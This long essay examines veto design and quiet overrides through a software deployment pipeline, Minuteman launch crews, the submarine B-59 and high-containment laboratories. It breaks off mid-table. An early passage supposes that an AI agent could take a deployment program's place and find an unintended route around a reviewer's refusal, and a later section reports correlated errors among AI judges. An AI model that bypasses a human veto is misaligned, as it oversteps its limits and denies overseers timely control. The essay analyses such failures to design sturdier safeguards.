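# Vetoes that no single insider or program can quietly override

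## What a veto is, and how many people it takes to override one

A veto is the power to stop an act by refusing, whatever the others decide. Organisations grant vetoes over acts that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as firing a missile or moving a very large sum of money. A veto's strength depends on how many people or programs it would take to go ahead despite the refusal, which rulebooks often leave out.

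Suppose a company sends each new version of its software through a deployment pipeline, the chain of automated and human steps that takes software or an AI model from development into use. Company policy requires both the author and a reviewer to approve every version. On Friday the reviewer finds a fault that could expose customer records, so she rejects the version. The pipeline ends with a deployment program that holds the password to the production servers, the machines customers use. Months earlier, an engineer who was tired of waiting for reviewers on holiday set this program to ship any version still unapproved after 24 hours. Because a rejected version is also unapproved, the program ships it on Saturday. If the reviewer checks the log on Monday, she will find an entry reading "deployed successfully".

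The engineer and the deployment program are both embedded actors, meaning people or programs inside a process that already have legitimate access to part of it. Together they produced a quiet override: the act went ahead despite a refusal, and neither the refuser nor an outside checker learned of it in time. A log entry made the day after records leak is too late. An emergency override is a deliberate, recorded way around a refusal for cases where waiting would do harm. If the engineer had pressed a button that shipped the version and paged the reviewer and her manager, the same faulty software would have gone out, but people who could pull it back would have known within minutes. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to run commands or change files, could take the deployment program's place. It might also find a route that no engineer had left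 open on purpose.

### Watching, taking part, approving, refusing

A two-person rule requires at least two authorised and competent people to be present for an act or to take part in it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a separate term for each version. Under *two-person control*, at least two authorised people keep material under continuous surveillance, and each must be able to spot an incorrect procedure. Under *dual authorization*, access requires the "presence and actions" of two people, so the second person has to act as well as watch. The US Department of Energy defines its *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* only by its aim, which is that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset.

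A watcher can raise an alarm or report what she saw, but the act can go ahead without her. Someone who must turn a key can veto the act by refusing, as long as nobody else can turn that key. When an act needs a set number of approvals, an approver's refusal blocks it only if the others cannot reach that number without her.

Separation of duties divides the steps of a task so that nobody can both commit and conceal a wrong. The Association of Corporate Treasurers, a professional body for people who manage company cash, defines it in nearly those terms and adds that some call it the "four eyes" principle. In the form banks call maker and checker, one person enters a transaction and another approves it. NIST's entry for *SoD* distinguishes a static version, in which no single user may ever hold two conflicting roles, from a dynamic one, in which the system checks at the moment of access. Its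 dynamic example is a two-person operation that any authorised user may begin and any other authorised user may complete. Nobody holds a veto under that rule, because an employee refused by one colleague can ask another.

The word "conceal" matters as much as "commit". Under NIST's security control on the subject, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, staff who administer access should not also administer audits. In the invented company, then, the engineer who can edit the deployment program's settings should not be able to edit its log.

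### Two keys, and who can change the lock

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), contains the classic statement for computers. One of its eight design principles, "separation of privilege", is that a lock that needs two keys is sturdier than a lock that needs one. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with pointing out the principle's relevance to computers in 1973, and took their examples from bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons. The lock is sturdier because different people, programs or organisations hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat it. The invented company has two approvers, but the deployment program holds the only key.

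Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles apply to quiet overrides. "Fail-safe defaults" means that the system denies access unless someone has granted it. The 24-hour timer reversed this by treating silence as permission. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that when a mechanism that permits access by default is faulty, it fails by allowing access, which people may not notice in normal use. "Complete mediation" means checking every access for authority, and they extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when staff tend to switch off the ordinary checks.

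Their most useful example here is the question of whether a user called O'Hara can get at file X. Answering it requires checking whether his name is on the file's access list, whether he can change the list, whether he can change who may change the list, and so on. The smallest overriding group is the fewest actors who can together carry out a refused act by any route, including changing the rules, so finding it requires the same checks. In the invented case, company policy requires two people, but the smallest overriding group has one member because the engineer can edit the timer alone.

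David Clark and David Wilson argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that businesses care more about who may alter their records than about who may read them, which had mostly been the concern of military computer security. In their model, staff can change important data only through approved programs, called well-formed transactions, and different people must perform the different parts of a task. In their purchasing example, separate employees authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment, so that one employee cannot pay for goods that never came.

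Clark and Wilson then dealt with O'Hara's climb by giving the power to change the rules and the power to use them to different people. A person who may create or certify an approved program may not run it on live data, and only the certifier may change the list of who may run which programs. Every transaction also writes to a log that users can add to but not erase. A certifier and a user acting together can still do what neither could do alone, so the smallest group that can override the rules has grown from one to two. Clark and Wilson suggested picking the people for a task at random, so that would-be conspirators could not count on being paired.

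### Counting refusals

Many systems require approval from at least k of n possible approvers, where k is called the quorum. US missile crews, for instance, launch by a count of votes. If r people refuse, n − r remain, and the act fails once n − r is smaller than k, which happens when r reaches n − k + 1. A blocking group is any set of approvers whose joint refusal stops the act, and the smallest has n − k + 1 members.

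With a quorum of 2 of 5, it takes four refusals to stop the act. If three people object, the other two can still go ahead within the rules. With 5 of 5, one refusal is enough, and this is the only quorum of five that gives each person a veto. A rule requiring k of n people is an asymmetric veto when stopping the act takes fewer people than starting it, which is true when k is greater than (n + 1)/2. At 3 of 5, starting and stopping each take three people.

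The choice of k is a tradeoff between passing bad acts and refusing good ones. Suppose each of five approvers passes 10% of bad acts and refuses 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

| Approvals required, of 5 | Refusals that block | Bad acts that pass | Good acts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
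| 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 23% |

The figures in the column of bad acts that pass are far too low, because people who check the same thing tend to miss the same thing. They make 4 of 5 look like a better trade-off than it is.

### Why two checks are weaker than they look

A common cause failure is one fault, deception or compromise that defeats several checks at once. Nuclear engineers have a simple way to put a number on it. Say that each of two checkers misses a bad act with probability p, and that a share β of those misses comes from a cause that blinds both. The common cause strikes with probability βp. Otherwise each checker has an independent chance (1 − β)p of missing, and both miss with probability ((1 − β)p)². The total is

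βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, both checkers miss about 2.6% of the time (0.02 + 0.0064), compared with 1% if they were independent.

The first term does not shrink as checkers are added. A third checker with the same blind spot lowers the figure from 2.6% to 2.05%, and a hundred more would not bring it below 2%. Halving β with only two checkers lowers it to 1.8%. Finding one colleague who sees the matter differently is therefore better than adding any number of checkers who share the blind spot.

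The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes this "beta factor" model in its handbook for risk analysts. The model covers only two cases, one component failing alone or the whole group failing together, and nuclear plants have mostly replaced it with more detailed models in their own risk analyses. The NRC still thinks it may help where data on shared failures are scarce, as they certainly are for human reviewers. With only two checkers, the simplification loses nothing, because there is no case between one failing and both failing.

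Nobody really knows what a realistic β is. The standard handbook method for human error in nuclear plants, THERP (the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), uses a closely related quantity, a degree of dependence a. If one task has failed, the next fails with probability a + (1 − a)p. The handbook sets a at 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. When both checkers have the same p, a is the correlation between their errors. In the example above it is about 18%, slightly above the moderate value. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook gave no documented basis for its values, which analysts have used unchanged for over four decades. The paper's own first estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, range from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each is based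 on one or two joint failures in at most 16 trials, so I would not rely on any single figure, but together they make 5% look optimistic.

*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) traces most linked human errors to a shared misunderstanding of the situation. An operator who misreads the situation is likely to get everything based on that misreading wrong, whereas a slip of the hand by an operator who understands the situation does not make her next error more likely. Changing the crew may not help, because a whole organisation can share the same misunderstanding, but new information can help if people do not explain it away. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who reads only the author's summary will probably repeat the author's mistake, while one who runs the software herself has a chance of avoiding it.

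Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. *Associations between double checking and medication administration*, an observational study, found that nurses nearly always complied but rarely checked independently of each other.

In that 2020 study, "primed" checks, in which the second nurse already knows the first one's answer, led to no fewer errors than a single nurse working alone. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, add that each checker may rely on the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. In a randomised simulation trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), independent double-checking helped experienced nurses catch more errors but did not help those early in their careers, so it matters that the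 definition of a two-person rule includes the word "competent".

Sometimes the common cause of failure is a criminal. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, opens with the 1983 robbery of the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow. Two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An employee working with the robbers identified the two guards, and the robbers forced them to give in by pouring a flammable liquid over them. Splitting the combination protected the gold against one dishonest guard but offered little protection against a gang that could threaten both guards at once.

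AI models that judge other models' work also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges, built from five small downloadable models, pick the better of two answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, above THERP's "high" level, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Strong models from different providers shared errors about as much as models from the same provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among models from the same developer, so it is unsettled whether using different vendors helps. Both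 papers found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Neither tested judges on dangerous releases, where the overlap could be larger or smaller.

### What vetoes cost

Every veto holder will sometimes refuse a good act. If three holders each wrongly refuse 5% of good acts, independently of one another, a good act gets past all three with probability 0.95³, so together they block 14% of good acts. Ten holders would block 40%. They block fewer when their mistakes overlap, and three holders who always refuse the same good acts block only 5%. But that overlap also makes the set of vetoes worse at catching bad acts.

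Checking takes time as well. Each double-check in the 2020 hospital study took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses. People who face burdens like these look for ways round them, as the engineer with the 24-hour timer did. If a designer provides no emergency override, people will probably create an unofficial one that leaves no record.

So the size of the quorum is only a starting point for judging a safeguard, and the same four questions apply to a missile, a bank transfer or a software release:

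- Who can refuse?
- Who can act anyway?
- Who can change the rule, or replace the person who refuses?
- Who would notice, and would they notice in time?

In the hypothetical company, the reviewer can refuse a deployment, but the deployment program can proceed anyway, or one engineer can change the rule, without anyone noticing before Monday.

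## Nuclear launch: Minuteman missile crews and the submarine B-59

American missile crews must launch when the president orders it and must never launch otherwise. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the US Air Force's public affairs staff, Wiese gives the official terms for these two duties. "Positive control" is the ability to launch on the president's order despite any obstacle, and "nuclear surety" is the ability to prevent any launch without that order. An officer who refuses to turn a key serves surety if the order is false but works against positive control if it is genuine. So under this system, a refusal does a lot to stop an unauthorised launch but very little to stop an authorised one.

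The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos. Two officers at a time staff each launch control centre, a buried capsule at least three miles from the nearest missile. Each centre is responsible for ten missiles, and five centres form a squadron, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting*.

### From the president's order to the key turn

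Only the president can order a launch. Knight-Boyle reconstructs the process in *All the King's Weapons*, a September 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists. The president gives the order to a military command centre, most likely the one in the Pentagon, and proves his identity with a code from a plastic card nicknamed the biscuit, which doesn't unlock any weapons. Staff at the centre turn the order into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. They could send it within a minute.

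Underground, both officers check the message against codes from a sealed container. They keep these codes and the launch keys in a small red box with two combination locks, one for each officer, so that neither can open it alone. The codes work only once and are void if their container is damaged. University of Arkansas Press' *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016) records an old maxim among crews that if the site cook brings a launch message down with your lunch and it authenticates, you act on it. Because the crews check the message and not the messenger, anyone who could produce a valid message would deceive all five crews at once, which is a common cause failure.

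The officers then enter the number of the strike plan into their computers and use the unlock code to "enable" the missiles. Major Christopher Picinni, who managed launch codes at a Wyoming base, compared this to cocking a pistol. To fire, the two officers must turn one key and three switches at the same time. Older consoles had two keys. At Delta One, a launch centre that is now a historic site, the keys were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*.

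A successful turn counts as one launch vote. The vote can go to any number of the squadron's 50 missiles, and two votes from different crews launch them, according to the Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. Missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order reaches the crews. Nobody can recall or disarm them after launch.

### How many officers it takes to stop a squadron

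Suppose the order is genuine and some of a squadron's ten officers refuse to carry it out. A crew cannot vote to launch if either of its officers refuses. Since votes from two of the five crews are enough to launch, the refusers can prevent it only if at least four crews each include one of them.

Four officers can block a launch by refusing if each belongs to a different crew. Six cannot if they make up three whole crews, because the other four officers can still send two votes. Any seven can, because three crews have only six people, so the seven must come from at least four crews.

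Refusers probably can't choose their seats, so the table shows how often a given number of them, placed at random across the squadron, would stop the launch. The last column adds a vote from an airborne launch centre, an aircraft whose crew can also command the missiles.

| Officers who refuse, of 10 | Launch blocked, ground crews only | Launch blocked if an aircraft also votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
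| 4 | 38% | 0% |
| 5 | 76% | 13% |
| 6 | 95% | 38% |
| 7 | 100% | 67% |
| 8 | 100% | 89% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

If every officer tossed a coin to decide whether to obey, the squadron would still launch 37% of the time, or 76% if the aircraft also voted to launch. Real officers would not decide independently, because they have the same training and receive the same short message. A squadron that refused would hold back only its own 50 missiles.

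Four officers are also enough to launch, but they fill only two crews, so this is the opposite of an asymmetric veto.

The sum assumes that a single vote has no effect, which may be wrong. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996), since replaced by later editions, required a "one-vote timer" to give other centres time to notice a lone launch command and cancel it. The minimum setting was 30 minutes on one version of the system and six hours on another. Such a timer makes sense only if a vote that nobody cancelled would eventually take effect. In that case, four crews could not stop the fifth merely by refusing to vote. Someone would have to send an inhibit command, the signal that cancels a launch.

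Under the 1996 rules, a crew that saw a launch command without having authenticated an order for it had to start inhibiting immediately. At least two centres had to be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. If a squadron had only one working centre, that centre's launch panel could normally hold only the inhibit code, so its crew, whom nobody else could stop, could stop a launch but not start one. Crews tested the inhibit command every day with the real code, but tested the enable command with a dummy.

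One centre's refusal is therefore a strong safeguard against a rogue crew, but the Air Force deliberately keeps it weak against a genuine order. Picinni told Wiese that the voting system lets several launch centres override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. The overridden officers could watch the launch on their displays but could not stop it.

### The aircraft

With a vote from the air, one willing ground crew is enough to launch, so refusers must block all five crews. Five refusers can do this if each is in a different crew, and any nine can, but eight who make up four whole crews cannot. Picinni went further, saying that even if every officer underground were compromised, the aircraft could launch the missiles once they were in a mode that accepts its radio commands. In that case, even ten refusers could not prevent a launch.

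The ground crews partly control access to that mode, because the aircraft's crew cannot command the missiles until the ground crews allow it or the missiles lose contact with them. To keep the aircraft out, the ground crews must renew what is in effect a stand-down order every six hours. If they leave the prompt unanswered for ten minutes, the missiles begin to accept commands from the air. Somebody still has to send a valid launch command. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains this to correct readers who took a 2020 report to mean that the missiles would fire by themselves. Robert Hopkins, a historian and retired Air Force pilot, added that any other launch centre can answer the prompt and that no such aircraft is routinely airborne.

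A refusal by all ten officers would therefore last only while they kept doing this part of their job. If they walked out, the aircraft would gain access within hours.

### Screening out the people who might refuse

The Air Force tries to prevent such a group from forming. Everyone who works with nuclear weapons must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program. Candidates for crew duty undergo a background investigation for a Top Secret clearance, a review of their medical records and a personal interview. Afterwards they must report anything that might affect their own reliability and watch their colleagues for the same signs. Bad debts, a death in the family or a prescription that causes drowsiness can lead to temporary removal. According to the University of Arkansas Press account, removal does not count as a black mark, which is important because people who expect punishment tend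 not to report problems.

The program serves both of the Air Force's aims by screening out people who seem more likely to launch without an order and people who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered to. The second group includes anyone who might hesitate for a good reason. Those who remain know that disobeying a lawful order carries up to five years' confinement in peacetime and possibly death in war. The Air Force has selected and trained both officers to agree, so their judgments are less independent than an outsider might assume from seeing two people with two keys.

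### Air Force Instruction 91-104

Launch votes guard against a crew that acts wrongly, but not against a technician alone with a warhead. U.S. Air Force Instruction 91-104, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (last edition 2013), addressed that risk by requiring units to identify "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people had to be present during any task. Each person had to be certified as reliable, trained in safety, assigned to that task and familiar with its safety requirements. Each also had to be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

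Anyone who saw a wrong act had to take immediate steps to stop it, but the second person held no key and so had no veto.

Some of the smaller provisions guarded against pairs that existed only on paper. Whoever controlled the entrance to a zone could not count as the partner of someone inside it. Two people with only interim certification could not form a team. To keep duties separate, staff who stored and counted the tamper seals could not install them.

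The instruction allowed departures from the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatened people's safety or a weapon's security. War-plan exercises did not qualify.

In March 2020 the Air Force folded Instruction 91-104 into Instruction 91-101, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which it revised in April 2022. Most of the rules survived, including the no-lone zones and the emergency exception, but the stated aim is now limited to what two people can achieve. In the 2013 text, the aim was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" a wrong act, and it is now to "minimize and detect opportunities" for one.

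Staff must now also report an emergency departure to the wing's weapons safety office, which is outside the team, and this makes the exception an emergency override in the full sense. For some maintenance at launch centres, the Air Force involves someone at another site as well. The maintenance team and the person watching the door each hold one of two lock combinations. The team checks the serial number of its seal with an off-site office when it closes the door and again when it breaks the seal, so an intruder who replaced the seal would have to match a number the office had already recorded.

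People do not always follow such rules. A list released under the Freedom of Information Act shows nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013. Many were mechanical failures, but some were deliberate violations of the safety rules.

### Eight zeroes

An unlock code restrains a crew only if the crew does not already know it. Bruce Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, maintained that every crew knew the code before 1977. By his account it was 00000000, and the launch checklist required crews to make sure the panel still showed eight zeroes before they turned their keys.

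The Air Force denied this in a document for Congress, stating that crews had never used a code of eight zeroes to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 technical manual shows the panel with all eight wheels at zero and specifies that setting "under normal conditions". The launch checklist of the time had crews turn a switch but had no step for entering a code, which suggests they would not have dialled in a different number in wartime. The March 1978 checklist has a step for entering a code and is the first in a series going back to 1962 to mention an unlock code.

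The strongest evidence is in the official history for 1977 of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missile force. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would then have more frequent shifts, so SAC proposed to let one officer sleep on duty. Blair wrote that officers had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the two-man rule, and that the Air Force had tolerated it. To compensate for having one officer asleep, SAC decided to remove the enable code from the launch centres and send it to crews only as part of a launch order. The history describes this as eliminating the centre's "independent launch capability", which implies that crews had such a capability before the change.

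The history does not give the digits, so the only evidence for the zeroes is the manual and the memory of Blair and other former officers. The digits matter less to the system's safety than where the code was kept. Before the change, four officers in two centres had everything they needed to launch. Afterwards they also needed a code from someone outside, so the smallest group that could launch without the president's order grew by at least one person, who worked elsewhere and answered to different superiors.

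The 1996 rules limited when an officer could sleep. Both had to be awake if, for example, the container of authentication codes was unlocked, the blast door was open or a tamper seal looked doubtful.

### No veto at the top

The crews' votes decide whether a squadron carries out an order, but nobody votes on whether the president should give it. Under what is known as sole authority, he does not have to consult anyone and can order a launch even if every adviser objects. In a 2023 survey, 61% of Americans said this made them somewhat or very uncomfortable.

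The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began partly as a restraint on generals. President Truman took control of atomic weapons in August 1945, after the military had planned the first bombings largely without him, and the National Security Council made presidential control official policy in 1948. Later presidents delegated some of this power. Eisenhower let certain commanders use nuclear weapons in a major attack if they could not reach him in time. From 1957, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Johnson revised these orders in 1968 after every adviser at the meeting recommended it. The last known permission of this kind ended in 1992. Over these decades, the number of people who could start a nuclear war fell to one, the president.

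Two former officials whom Knight-Boyle interviewed defend the result. General C. Robert Kehler once led US Strategic Command, which commands the country's nuclear forces, and Greg Weaver worked on nuclear strategy for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Their argument depends on political scientist Peter Feaver's distinction between the military waking up the president and the president waking up the military.

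When satellites detect incoming missiles, the military wakes the president. He would have less than ten minutes to decide, and if the United States required a second person's consent, an enemy might hope to prevent any response by killing or isolating that person. If the president calls unprompted, he has no such deadline. Kehler said that officers would then ask why they were having the conversation and bring in senior advisers. They would first say they needed more information, rather than refuse. If the order proved illegal, they would have to refuse it. Nuclear strikes must meet the same legal tests of necessity, distinction and proportionality as any other attack, and Weaver thinks a president cannot start a nuclear war just because he feels like it.

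Kehler conceded that officers could theoretically carry out a plainly illegal order, though he thought it implausible. Weaver conceded that there is not much protection against a president who becomes erratic during a war, when far more orders would be lawful. He said a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians, for example, could count as proportionate if planners could show that it would save 170 million Americans.

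The critics think this relies too heavily on a handful of officers. The launch crews do not know why an order was given and, as Feaver testified to the Senate in 2017, everyone presumes that orders from above are legal. Only senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command have both the information and the opportunity to refuse. Even their duty to refuse covers only illegal orders, so they have no veto over a lawful order that is a terrible mistake.

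Some officials who distrusted a president have added their own informal checks on launch orders. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about Nixon's behaviour, told the military to check any launch order with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. In the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him about any such order. Neither instruction had legal force, so an officer could have ignored it and obeyed the president. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman call such safeguards unreliable and bad for the constitution.

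William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina worry more about haste. They argue that present policy pushes a president towards launching on a warning alone, because ICBMs in fixed silos may be destroyed if he waits. Weaver himself said that a warning is almost never absolutely certain.

| Proposal | What it would change | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Markey and Lieu's bill (January 2025) | Congress must approve a nuclear first strike | Handles a war already under way badly; may conflict with the president's powers as commander-in-chief |
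| Peters's bill (May 2025) | The defence secretary must certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal | Officials could disagree about what counts as a first strike |
| Betts and Waxman | The defence secretary certifies that an order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal, except under enemy attack | Could cause delay and confusion; gives unelected officials a veto in practice |
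| Perry and Collina | Take ICBMs off alert and stop launching on warning | Weaver: guidance systems may not restart, and rivals might race to re-alert in a crisis |
| Feaver | Build missile defences good enough to let the president wait | Cost and feasibility; rivals can build more missiles |
| Two-person control | A second senior official must agree to every launch | The official may be dead, out of reach or in disagreement during an attack |

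Knight-Boyle finds no alternative with acceptable drawbacks and concludes that only abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the risk. Her objections are persuasive against requiring a second consent for every launch. They are weaker against requiring it only for first strikes, because Kehler himself defends the system by saying that officers have time for questions when no attack is under way. A compulsory signature would add little delay if he is right, and if he is wrong, the country lacks the check he believes it has.

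Deciding who should sign is harder. The president appoints the defence secretary and the attorney general and can dismiss both, so he could replace either one who refused with someone who would agree. He cannot dismiss members of Congress, but they would need the most time and would find it hardest to keep the matter secret.

### B-59

American missile submarines follow a different rule from missile squadrons. A launch reportedly requires the participation of the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer, so any one of them should be able to stop it unless someone else takes over that officer's post. The most famous refusal in nuclear history happened on a Soviet submarine, but it is far from clear that the man credited with it had a formal right to refuse.

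On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers were hunting the diesel submarine B-59 in the Atlantic. It was one of four that Moscow had sent towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo as well as conventional ones. The Americans, who did not know about the nuclear torpedoes, dropped practice depth charges to signal B-59 to surface. Washington had told Moscow about these signals, but Soviet officers later said the information never reached them. The submarine's batteries were low, the air inside was foul and very hot, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no contact with Moscow.

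The dramatic version of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board and whose recollections appeared in 2002. In his telling, Savitsky lost his temper, shouted that war might already have started, and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. After talking to Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the boat's political officer, Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface. Orlov described a consultation, not the vote in many retellings, where two men said yes and Arkhipov said no.

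In Arkhipov's own account, the most dangerous moment came later, after the submarine had surfaced. In a talk in Moscow in 1997, the year before he died, he described American aircraft flying very low over it, firing near it and blinding the men on the bridge with searchlights. He said a captain in that position might have taken this for an attack, dived and used his weapons. He did not claim to have vetoed anything. Gary Slaughter, an officer on the American destroyer *Cony*, also remembered a confrontation on the surface, in which an aircraft dropped flares, B-59 turned its torpedo tubes towards his ship, and he apologised by signal lamp.

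The accounts may describe two separate scares on the same day, or someone may have misremembered the hour of a single scare. Some other veterans of the deployment have doubted that Savitsky gave the order at all. Orlov was recalling a conversation from four decades earlier, and Savitsky left no published account.

The captains' instructions are also in dispute. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded the submarine B-4, remembered a senior officer telling the captains before they left that they could fire the nuclear torpedo if an attack tore a hole in the hull. Aleksei Dubivko, the captain of B-36, wrote that firing it required a special order from Moscow. By Dubivko's account, Savitsky had no right to fire, whatever his colleagues thought, while Ketov's account apparently left the decision to the captain. Neither man mentioned needing the chief of staff's consent.

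No published Soviet order confirms the popular claim that B-59 needed three officers to agree to fire the nuclear torpedo, where the other boats needed two, because Arkhipov was aboard. Arkhipov held the same rank as Savitsky and a senior post in the brigade, but Savitsky commanded the boat. On the evidence so far, Arkhipov probably had influence rather than a veto. If Savitsky had ignored him, only the torpedo officer and his men could have stopped the launch, since the weapon apparently had no lock that needed a code from Moscow. Nobody outside the submarine would have known about the disagreement until the torpedo exploded.

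Arkhipov had advantages that a Minuteman officer lacks. He was aboard the same submarine as the man giving the order, and he could judge the situation for himself and argue. He also had a reputation for staying calm, having served on the submarine K-19 during its reactor accident the year before. His presence depended on staffing. The brigade's commander was on B-4 and Arkhipov, its chief of staff, was on B-59, so the captains of B-36 and B-130 had no officer of similar standing to consult.

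## High-containment laboratories: the dispute over a two-person rule

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause severe disease when people breathe them in. Level 4, the highest, is for those that often kill and are hard to treat, such as the Ebola virus. Staff there usually wear sealed suits with their own air supply. In 2008 American scientists and officials began to argue over whether people in these laboratories should have to work in pairs, as technicians do in the no-lone zones around nuclear weapons.

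The US government keeps a list of select agents, the microbes and toxins it considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The list had more than 80 entries at the time of the dispute. To hold a select agent, an institution must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* (Jonsson, Cole and colleagues, 2013) traces these rules to a 1996 law on transfers of such agents, which Congress strengthened after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001.

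### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a longtime researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins died by suicide that July, before prosecutors charged him, so no court has tested the evidence. Part of the FBI's case was that he had spent unusually long hours alone in his laboratory at night shortly before the letters were posted.

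Ivins had legitimate access to the bacteria, and at night nobody was with him who could object. If the FBI was right, he did not have to break in or deceive anyone.

In autumn 2008, Katsnelson's *How to fix biosecurity?* quoted Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, as arguing that if laboratories like Ivins's had had video cameras in their workspaces and a two-person rule in 2001, "in all likelihood the anthrax mailings would not have occurred". Ebright also thought the debate focused on the wrong laboratories. Ivins worked at level 3, and Ebright counted some 400 level 3 laboratories with about 15,000 staff, compared with five institutions with a level 4 laboratory. He said the only specific federal requirement for physical security was a lock on the laboratory door.

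His claim about the mailings is also an opinion. It covers a camera and a second person together, so it is no reason to think that either would have added much to the other.

### The directors' objection

The directors of all the major level 4 laboratories in the United States met in 2008 and opposed the rule. *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule* (LeDuc, Holbrook and colleagues, 2009) sets out their consensus. They objected to an arrangement in which one person works while another is there only to watch.

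On an ordinary day, two or more people already work near each other in a level 4 laboratory, so the rule would matter in the evenings, at weekends and whenever one project finished before another. Somebody would then have to enter or stay just to satisfy the rule. The directors expected the person at the bench to hurry so that the colleague could leave. The colleague would also be a distraction and would spend time among deadly microbes for no scientific purpose. The directors cited research on human error which found that time pressure, stress, distraction and interruptions all make mistakes more likely.

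They preferred cameras, which every American level 4 laboratory already had. Staff outside can steer a camera to follow someone and raise the alarm without going in. A motion detector or an opened freezer can start a recording. Most freezers that hold select agents also log who takes material out, so the laboratory has both a name and a picture.

The directors did want a second person for some tasks:

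- handling animals, especially monkeys and other primates
- maintenance that involves ladders or a risk of falling
- moving heavy or awkward objects
- supervising trainees who have not yet qualified to work alone

In each case the second person protects someone from an accident, not the public from a thief.

This consensus rests on expert judgement. Nobody compared accidents or thefts in laboratories with and without an observer. The experts also ran the laboratories that the rule would apply to, and they would have had to find the staff for it. But they knew the work better than almost anyone, and their point about time pressure is plausible.

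LeDuc and colleagues' claim that video gives greater assurance is weaker. They wrote that laboratories can typically store images indefinitely, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that laboratories kept recordings for anything from a few weeks to a year. In 2009 the board concluded that neither cameras nor the two-person rule was effective as laboratories then used them. It thought the rule had too many disadvantages to become standard practice, and recommended better cameras.

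Not every institution shared the directors' view. Two of LeDuc's co-authors worked at Boston University, which had announced in 2008 that its new level 4 laboratory would have both cameras and a two-person rule. The Southern Research Institute, a contract research organisation, already used both at level 3. It had tightened its security after accidentally shipping live anthrax to the research institute of a children's hospital in 2004. Its experience suggests that a level 3 laboratory can operate under the rule, but is not evidence that the rule has prevented any incidents.

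According to Ebright, the directors' alternative, cameras in the workspace, was also missing from most level 3 laboratories, where someone like Ivins might work.

### Watching and refusing

People disagreed partly because they used "two-person rule" to mean different things. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a review by a committee of outside experts, distinguished five arrangements.

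| Arrangement | What the other person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
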